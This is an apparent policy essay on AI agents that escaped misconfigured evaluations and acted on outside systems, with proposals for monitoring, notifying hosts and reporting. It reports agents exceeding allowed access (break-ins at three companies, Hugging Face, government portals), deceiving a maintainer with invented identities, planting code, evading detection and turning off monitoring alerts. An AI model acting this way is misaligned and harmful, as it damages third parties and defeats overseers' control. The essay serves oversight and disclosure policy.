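The agents in Anthropic's July disclosure were online because of a configuration error. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its outside testing partner, Irregular. The models had been told to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario, so they could mistake a real company's machine for part of it. They got into three organisations by simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

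The model recognised a real production system and stopped in only one of the three cases, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the agent to notice a mistake in the setup. Misconfigured evaluations also let models from Meta and Google into outside companies' systems, so the problem isn't unique to Anthropic.

Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Lowenstein Sandler contrasts this with OpenAI, which took about a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own tests. By then the victim had contacted the FBI. The comparison makes Anthropic look faster than it was, because its earliest incident dates from April and nobody at the company found it for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic could have found it much sooner by spending a day or two reading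 transcripts.

Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed the break-ins either, according to PBS. Waiting for hosts to complain would have left those break-ins undiscovered.

Irregular could have caught the error even more easily with a short program that tried to open a public website from inside the test environment, which would have shown within seconds that the connection was open. PBS reports that Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular. Involving Irregular makes sense because it knew the setup, but it also means that the two companies involved in the misunderstanding investigated it together.

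### May an evaluator expose outsiders to a risk in order to measure it?

AISI defends its work by saying that it exists to find such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation" before more capable models are in wide use. The public benefits from knowing that a model will invent people to deceive a maintainer. But a test in which an agent sent malicious files to strangers was not fully controlled.

Researchers who experiment on people work under stricter rules. The Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations, normally requires informed consent. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell the subjects about the research afterwards.

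AISI would do well on the last condition, because it worked with GitHub to inform the users the agent had contacted. It would struggle with the first, because malicious code in a public project can reach everyone who installs it, and that is more than a minimal risk.

The Common Rule doesn't bind AISI, a British institute, and it might not cover such a test even in the United States, because AISI was studying a model and not the maintainer. A similar question arose at the University of Minnesota, where researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would accept it. The university's ethics board had decided that this wasn't research on people. In 2021 a Linux maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The board's reading of the rules was defensible, but the maintainers had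 still spent time on an experiment they hadn't agreed to.

Requiring consent for every risk would go too far, though. American states let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without asking each pedestrian, on conditions such as insurance and, for many tests, a trained driver who can take over. But in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. An evaluator that relies on one employee to watch an agent for hours runs a similar risk that the employee will stop paying attention.

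An evaluator may reasonably expose hosts to small, reversible risks that the hosts already accept from visitors, such as a modest number of page requests. But it shouldn't let agents deceive strangers or plant code. The maintainer benefited no more from AISI's test than everyone else did, and a volunteer could have taken the maintainer's place.

California argues that the potential harm of OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK. AISI's test runs also have less social value than it first appears, because AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. So even a test on real people hasn't settled how the agent treats people it believes to be real.

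### Duties before, during and after a run

| Party | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Set limits on outside actions; name someone who can stop the run | Monitor outside actions; pause if one can't be shown to be within the limits | Keep the records and search them |
| Outside evaluator | Justify any internet access; test the connection | Monitor live; stop an agent that leaves the limits | Read the transcripts within days and share them with the developer |
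| Cloud provider | Publish a contact for complaints | Forward complaints; suspend machines if the customer doesn't respond | Keep records of who rented them |
| Host | None | None | None |
| Outside researcher | Agree on access and confidentiality | None | Check a sample of the developer's records |

A developer has to set limits first because its monitoring system can't detect a forbidden action until someone has decided what is forbidden. Naming someone with the power to stop the run avoids a repeat of 27 June, when the run continued even though responders understood much of what was happening. If the agents are supposed to use only stored web pages, any write action on an outside site should trigger a pause. A later search catches what live monitoring misses, but it needs records that go back many months.

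When an outside evaluator runs the agents, it should monitor them live because it controls the machines. The developer should read the transcripts afterwards. If both had the same job at the same time, each could leave it to the other. AISI has accepted many of the evaluator's duties. It plans to require staff to justify internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. Irregular's mistake is the reason for testing the connection, and Anthropic's quick review shows that reading the transcripts within days is realistic.

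The cloud provider's duties are light because it sees little of what its customers do. DseWiki's moderator didn't know whose agents were writing, but could have traced their internet addresses to Microsoft. If Microsoft had forwarded a complaint on 2 June, when the moderator began deleting posts, OpenAI could have learned of the problem almost three weeks before its first known visit. Microsoft could have done this without understanding the wiki. Because anyone can send a false complaint, the provider should suspend a customer only after giving it a chance to answer. The provider's rental records matter most when an operator is hiding.

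The table gives hosts no duties because the agents' runs are not their project. In its complaint, California objects to making outsiders "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. Many hosts will still want to block agents or report them. A host that reports an agent does the developer a favour, and the developer should treat the report as an alarm.

Researchers can't stop an agent's run, so requiring them to monitor it live would achieve little. Having them check it afterwards is worthwhile because the developer decides what the public hears. California alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of at least 80 losses of control, according to Infobae.

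OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to material such as experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or its intellectual property. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the researchers should choose which runs to sample, because otherwise they may see only the ones OpenAI is comfortable showing them.

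### Would these duties make realistic testing impossible?

Evaluators could object that a real attacker can use the whole internet without a supervisor, so a test with limits would underestimate what a model can do and leave the public less safe.

An agent can use the same tools and websites while it is monitored, but stopping it limits what the evaluator can learn. AISI learned how far an agent would carry its deception partly because the activity went on for days. If a monitor had ended the run at the first false identity, AISI wouldn't have seen the agent try to hide what it had done.

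An evaluator can recover some of that knowledge by continuing the test on a simulated code platform, with volunteers playing the maintainers. This would be slower and less convincing than testing on a live platform. But AISI already builds simulated networks and says all its other evaluations use fine-grained controls on internet access, so useful testing has evidently been possible under such limits.

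The duties would rule out tests of how an agent treats strangers who don't know they are part of a test. Evaluators would lose useful information, but they should accept that, as medical researchers do when they can't get consent for a risky trial.

Small evaluators can more reasonably object to the work involved, because a reliable monitoring system is much harder for a team of five to build than for OpenAI. The developer should therefore supply one along with the model, since it has to build the system for its own runs anyway. Checking the alarms need not take long. At ten minutes a run, checking AISI's 122 runs would have taken about twenty hours of staff time.

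## When and whom to notify

A developer can see what its agents did through monitoring, but the host learns this only if someone tells it. The developer can notify the host, report the incident to an authority, or publish an account of it. These are separate duties because each audience needs the information for different reasons.

The host needs to know quickly which pages changed and which passwords to replace. An authority can compare incidents at several companies and warn affected hosts that the developers missed. Publication lets outsiders check the developer's account and lets other developers look for the same fault. The developer should notify the host within days, even if the investigation is unfinished. A public report can wait until the host has fixed any flaw, and it can leave out the host's name.

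OpenAI mixed up the duty to publish and the duty to notify the owner when it explained its silence about DseWiki. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, called the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared". That may explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki, but not why it didn't write to the wiki's owner.

### Who learned what, and when

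The table shows how four hosts found out. The blank cell is a date that nobody has published.

| Case | When the agents acted | When OpenAI knew | When the host learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Some staff apparently by 21 June | Noticed spam on 2 June; OpenAI's part became public on 4 September | The moderator noticed the spam; outside researchers traced it |
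| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Between 10 and 24 September | OpenAI, in a review of its records |
| Wikimedia | Some of the traffic in May | | By 5 October | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 20 July | Of the break-in by 16 July; of OpenAI's part by 21 July | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI says it made the link |

The June date for OpenAI's staff comes from visits that collusion.wiki found in the wiki's records. The moderator's date comes from Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it connected them to the break-in a day later. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

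The delay before a host is notified includes the time the developer takes to notice the activity and the time it then takes to write to the host. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 58 days to notice and another four to six weeks to send its notices. On DseWiki, the first known visit by OpenAI's staff came 28 days after the first edit, but Leitner still hadn't heard from the company 80 days after that visit. The Medicare agency would have benefited most from better monitoring, while DseWiki mainly needed OpenAI to email Leitner after the visit.

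A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware can shorten only the wait between awareness and notice. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have told the Medicare agency around 18 August, more than three weeks before it first notified any of the Australian agencies. It would have told DseWiki's owner by 24 June. The agents had stopped by then, but the moderator still had about five weeks of cleanup left.

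The Medicare delay mattered even though no patient's records were involved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files to the service. An agency that doesn't know this can't replace the credentials or look for the files. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reports that the notice, when it finally came, went to a public mailbox. A company can be excused for not knowing how to reach the owner of a dormant wiki, but it can notify a national government through its cybersecurity agency.

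The prime minister made the case public on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A negative answer like this is still useful because it narrows the host's search, although the host has to trust the company's review.

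Like OpenAI, Anthropic has been slow to disclose an incident. Its model sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police site on 18 July, and the company disclosed it on 9 October, 83 days later. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, which makes the harm look smaller.

Sometimes an outside researcher notifies the host instead of the developer. The same timeline records that Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September about failed attempts to hack the national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI. A researcher in that position can only tell the host that something happened, while the developer could also say whether it was responsible and whether the activity had stopped.

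### OpenAI's rules since September

On 25 September OpenAI published criteria for notifying hosts. According to the text quoted by thezvi, OpenAI starts with cases where its models "may have bypassed" security controls or impaired the availability of a service, or where misaligned behaviour "negatively impacted third-party websites or services". Zahn reports that the company prefers to notify when it is unclear whether data was meant to be public. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI said a notice doesn't necessarily mean anyone's private information or system was compromised.

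The Australian notices show how much doubtful cases can vary. In New South Wales, agents used a crime-mapping tool that sends credentials to every visitor's browser, and it returned internal logs and settings. In Victoria, they found an exposed access key to a health reporting system, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the agency had meant the data to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents apparently downloaded only public material and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI was right to notify all three agencies anyway, since only they knew what they had intended to publish.

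The criteria would have covered most of the cases known so far. The Hugging Face, Medicare portal and RubyGems incidents involved bypassed controls. The outage of Wikimedia's query service qualifies if OpenAI's agents may have contributed to it. The DseWiki incident meets the third criterion if OpenAI counts the loss of a volunteer's evenings as a negative effect. It probably does now, because its examples of agent spam include using public wiki pages as message boards.

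The published criteria don't clearly require reporting failed attacks. An agent that tried and failed to break into Wikimedia's Etherpad, for example, bypassed nothing and may have slowed nothing down. OpenAI's notice to the Australian institute suggests that the company may report such attempts anyway. The criteria should require these reports, because a host can learn from a failed attack about a weakness that the next visitor could exploit.

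The criteria also contain no deadline. OpenAI notifies hosts "on a rolling basis", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company's review works backwards month by month from the Hugging Face attack. A host that agents visited in March may therefore be notified long after one they visited in June. Reviewers should move any case with stolen credentials that still work to the front, although working backwards is convenient for them.

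OpenAI generally doesn't name the hosts, but they can publish the information themselves, as MeriTalk notes. This is fair to a small host that doesn't want to advertise a weakness. Thezvi complains that OpenAI lets the targets decide what becomes public, and that it made its announcements on Friday afternoons, when fewer people read the news.

A developer can publish an account of each case without naming the host. It could give the kind of site, what the agents did, and the dates when the agents acted, the developer noticed, and the host found out. Some hosts want more disclosed, and they should be able to choose that. For example, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

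In mid-September, OpenAI announced a separate framework for publishing findings about misalignment, along with six reports. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online. Over time OpenAI wants to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

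These rules are sensible for choosing what researchers should read but would be bad for choosing whom to warn. Researchers learn very little from the tenth wiki that agents fill with notes, but its moderator has as much to clean up as the first wiki's moderator did. One of the six reports describes agents that shared files through public file-hosting websites when they couldn't reach each other's local files. The finding is about the agents, but the file hosts might also want to know that agents stored files on their servers.

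Both processes continued into October, when OpenAI gave notice of a sixth Australian government site and, on 20 October, published another misalignment report, on agents that had switched off monitoring alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that this report listed no affected outsiders, so the incident warranted publication but not notice to any host.

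### What existing laws require

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. None of those in the table makes a developer tell the host.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU data protection law) | Whoever controls the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
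| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 (EU cybersecurity law) | Operators of important services, mostly medium-sized or large | National authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | A significant impact on the operator's own services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property |
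| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Closely follows California's |

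The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR's notification deadline to 96 hours and to require notification only for breaches that pose a high risk.

The first two laws put the duty on the party whose system someone entered. When agents broke into Hugging Face, any duty under the GDPR to report a breach of its users' data fell on Hugging Face. US state breach laws generally work the same way. Lawmakers had good reason to do this, because they expected intruders to be criminals, who wouldn't report their own break-ins, and because the company that holds the data knows whose it is.

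Neither reason applies well when the intruder is another company's agent. OpenAI has an address, lawyers and a full record of what its agents did, while the host may not know that anything happened. A 72-hour notification period couldn't have started for the Medicare agency in June, because the agency didn't know about the intrusion.

A developer whose agents cause a data breach can still have a duty to report it under the GDPR when the data is the developer's own, as with the ChatGPT users' images that OpenAI's agents posted elsewhere. If an image showed an identifiable person in Europe and posting it put that person at risk, OpenAI probably had to report the breach itself.

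The AI laws do require developers to give notice, but only of severe events. The EU's code gives them two days to report a model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack might qualify as a cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI could reply that it carried out the attack mainly with an unreleased research model, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

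California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same term and lists external reporting as the last part of its response to such an incident.

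Agent spam on a wiki falls far below most of these thresholds. DseWiki is too small to fall under NIS2, and a few dozen hours of cleanup is hardly serious harm to property. The strongest argument for reporting under California's law is that the agents discussed how to avoid detection and shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI would answer that posting tobacco statistics on an old wiki doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and it would probably win.

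The GDPR could place the duty to consider reporting on the wrong party. If an agent had overwritten a page that contained someone's name, this might count as altering personal data. The volunteer who runs the wiki would then have to consider whether to report it within 72 hours, although the risk to anyone would probably be too low to require a report.

The claim that agent spam triggers no duty is therefore probably right for DseWiki. Even if California's law did apply, the report would go to a state emergency office in Sacramento, not to the wiki's owner. The owner couldn't get a copy through a public records request, because the state's public records law exempts such reports.

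Traffic law deals with the same problem better. In California, a driver who hits a parked car must find its owner or leave a conspicuous note giving their name, address and an explanation of what happened. The driver must also tell the police. The duty falls on the person who knows about the damage, covers even a scratched door, and doesn't depend on fault. A short statute could apply the same rule to developers and other operators whose agents change or damage someone else's site.

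### What a notice should contain

Software companies already have a routine for reporting problems to strangers, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the finding. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days.

OpenAI has followed this routine itself. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software, including those found with AI agents. On 26 June its agents exploited a flaw that gave them administrator access to its package server, and by 8 July the company had told JFrog, the software's maker. By then OpenAI had apparently told DseWiki's owner nothing, although some of its staff had been reading the wiki for more than two weeks. The company was used to reporting software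 flaws and knew whom to tell, but nobody there seems to have been responsible for contacting a wiki.

A notice about an agent needs more than a flaw report, because the sender has already affected the host's system. It should cover:

- who ran the agents, and how the host can check that the notice is genuine
- when the agents acted, from which addresses and under which names
- what they read, what they changed and what they tried without success
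- whether they have stopped, and what keeps them from returning
- any flaw they used and how to close it
- what data from the site the developer has kept
- what help or payment the developer offers
- when it will write again, and whom else it has told

A developer won't know all of this within 72 hours. It should send what it has, mark what is uncertain and add the rest later, as companies are already expected to do when they report to an authority under NIS2. It shouldn't offer help on the condition that the host stays silent or gives up legal claims, at least until the host knows the full extent of the damage.

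Suppose that OpenAI had stopped the wiki agents on 22 June and decided to write two days later. Its notice, in German and English, could have read:

> To the operator of DseWiki and to Helmut Leitner
> 24 June 2026
>
> AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal experiment have edited your wiki without your permission. The first edit that we know of was on 24 May. In the past week or so they made about 13,000 edits, and we are sorry for the work this has caused you. The agents used your pages to exchange answers to research questions. Some used an account with a name very close to an administrator's. Some tried to plant code that would run in your visitors' browsers. We don't yet know whether it worked, so we suggest treating any unfamiliar page with caution. We stopped the run on 22 June and have blocked our research machines from your site. Your wiki can save a change when a program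 merely opens a web address, and other programs could use this too. Turning off editing would prevent it until you can change the software. We attach a list of the pages, names and internet addresses involved. If you agree, we will prepare a file that restores your wiki to its state on 23 May. If you prefer to do the work yourselves, we will pay 50 euros an hour, including for time already spent. You don't have to sign anything or give up any claim. We have kept copies of the pages our agents opened and will tell you what they contain. We won't name your wiki publicly without your consent. You can check this notice by entering its reference number on our website or by calling the person named below. We will write again by 1 July, and at once if any agent returns.

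The letter is only about 280 words long, and most of the facts in it were visible on the wiki's pages. With the letter, the owner could have closed the wiki to editing before the agents came back on 1 July. OpenAI would also have had to check its block before making a promise about it, which might have prevented the July edits.

### Would hosts drown in trivial notices?

A low threshold for notification could send hosts too many messages about harmless activity. Wikimedia's servers receive requests from a great many programs, and sending a notice about each one would be worse than sending none. Hosts who get many pointless notices may also stop reading them and miss an important one, such as a report of a stolen password.

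Suppose a notice takes the host *r* hours to read and check, and has probability *p* of saving the host *s* hours of investigation. It saves time on average if *p* × *s* > *r*. If reading and checking takes fifteen minutes and a useful notice saves five hours, the developer should send it whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being useful. That supports OpenAI's rule of notifying when in doubt, but not a notice for every page an agent opens.

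Developers can limit the number of notices by sending each host one per run, however many agents took part. They need to report anything that an agent wrote, bypassed or tried to bypass, but ordinary reading only if the traffic may have slowed the site. Under these rules, Wikimedia might have received one letter covering its practice pages, citation tool, Etherpad and query service, and could have skipped much of its own search. OpenAI's first hundred or so notices went to more than 100 organisations, so few hosts can have received many of them.

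### Would a notice invite a lawsuit?

A notice gives the host evidence against the developer, and the developer's lawyers will see it as an admission of fault. It also shows what the developer knew and when, which matters under laws that punish only knowing access. A developer that fears liability may send a vague or late notice, or decide not to look for unintended effects.

Hospitals have also worried that admitting mistakes would bring more lawsuits. From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system told patients about medical errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study led by Allen Kachalia found that new claims fell by about a third afterwards. The study couldn't show that disclosure caused the fall, and patients differ from websites in many ways.

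Failing to disclose an incident also carries legal risks. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after he hid a data breach.

Lawmakers could make companies less afraid to notify hosts by providing that a notice, an apology or an offer to pay isn't an admission of fault. The host could still use the facts in the notice, so careless companies wouldn't be protected. The law should also make late notice expensive, for instance by adding a penalty for each day after the deadline. Otherwise a company that expects few hosts to discover anything would still save money by keeping quiet.

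### What if the host has no address?

Many small sites list no contact, and their owners may have stopped maintaining them years ago. Some sites publish a file called security.txt, which tells people where to report a security problem, but a wiki from around 2000 is unlikely to have one.

A message on the site itself is like a note left under a windscreen wiper. On DseWiki, the moderator might have mistaken a genuine notice for more spam and deleted it, because about half of the agents' names already pointed to OpenAI and one account imitated an administrator. The notice therefore needs a reference number that the reader can check on the developer's own website.

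The developer can also write to the server's provider, in this case Leitner, whom reporters managed to find. If that fails, the developer can ask a national computer security response team to pass the message on. NIS2 requires every EU country to name such a team to connect people who find software flaws with those who can fix them, and passing a notice to a wiki owner would be a small extension of that work.

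For the few hosts that nobody can reach, the developer should keep a public list of affected sites, without details that would help an attacker. An owner who returns after a year could then find their site on the list and claim the help that a notice would have offered. Owners who can't be found are also the least likely to notice an agent on their sites, so the developer should block its agents from those sites in the meantime.
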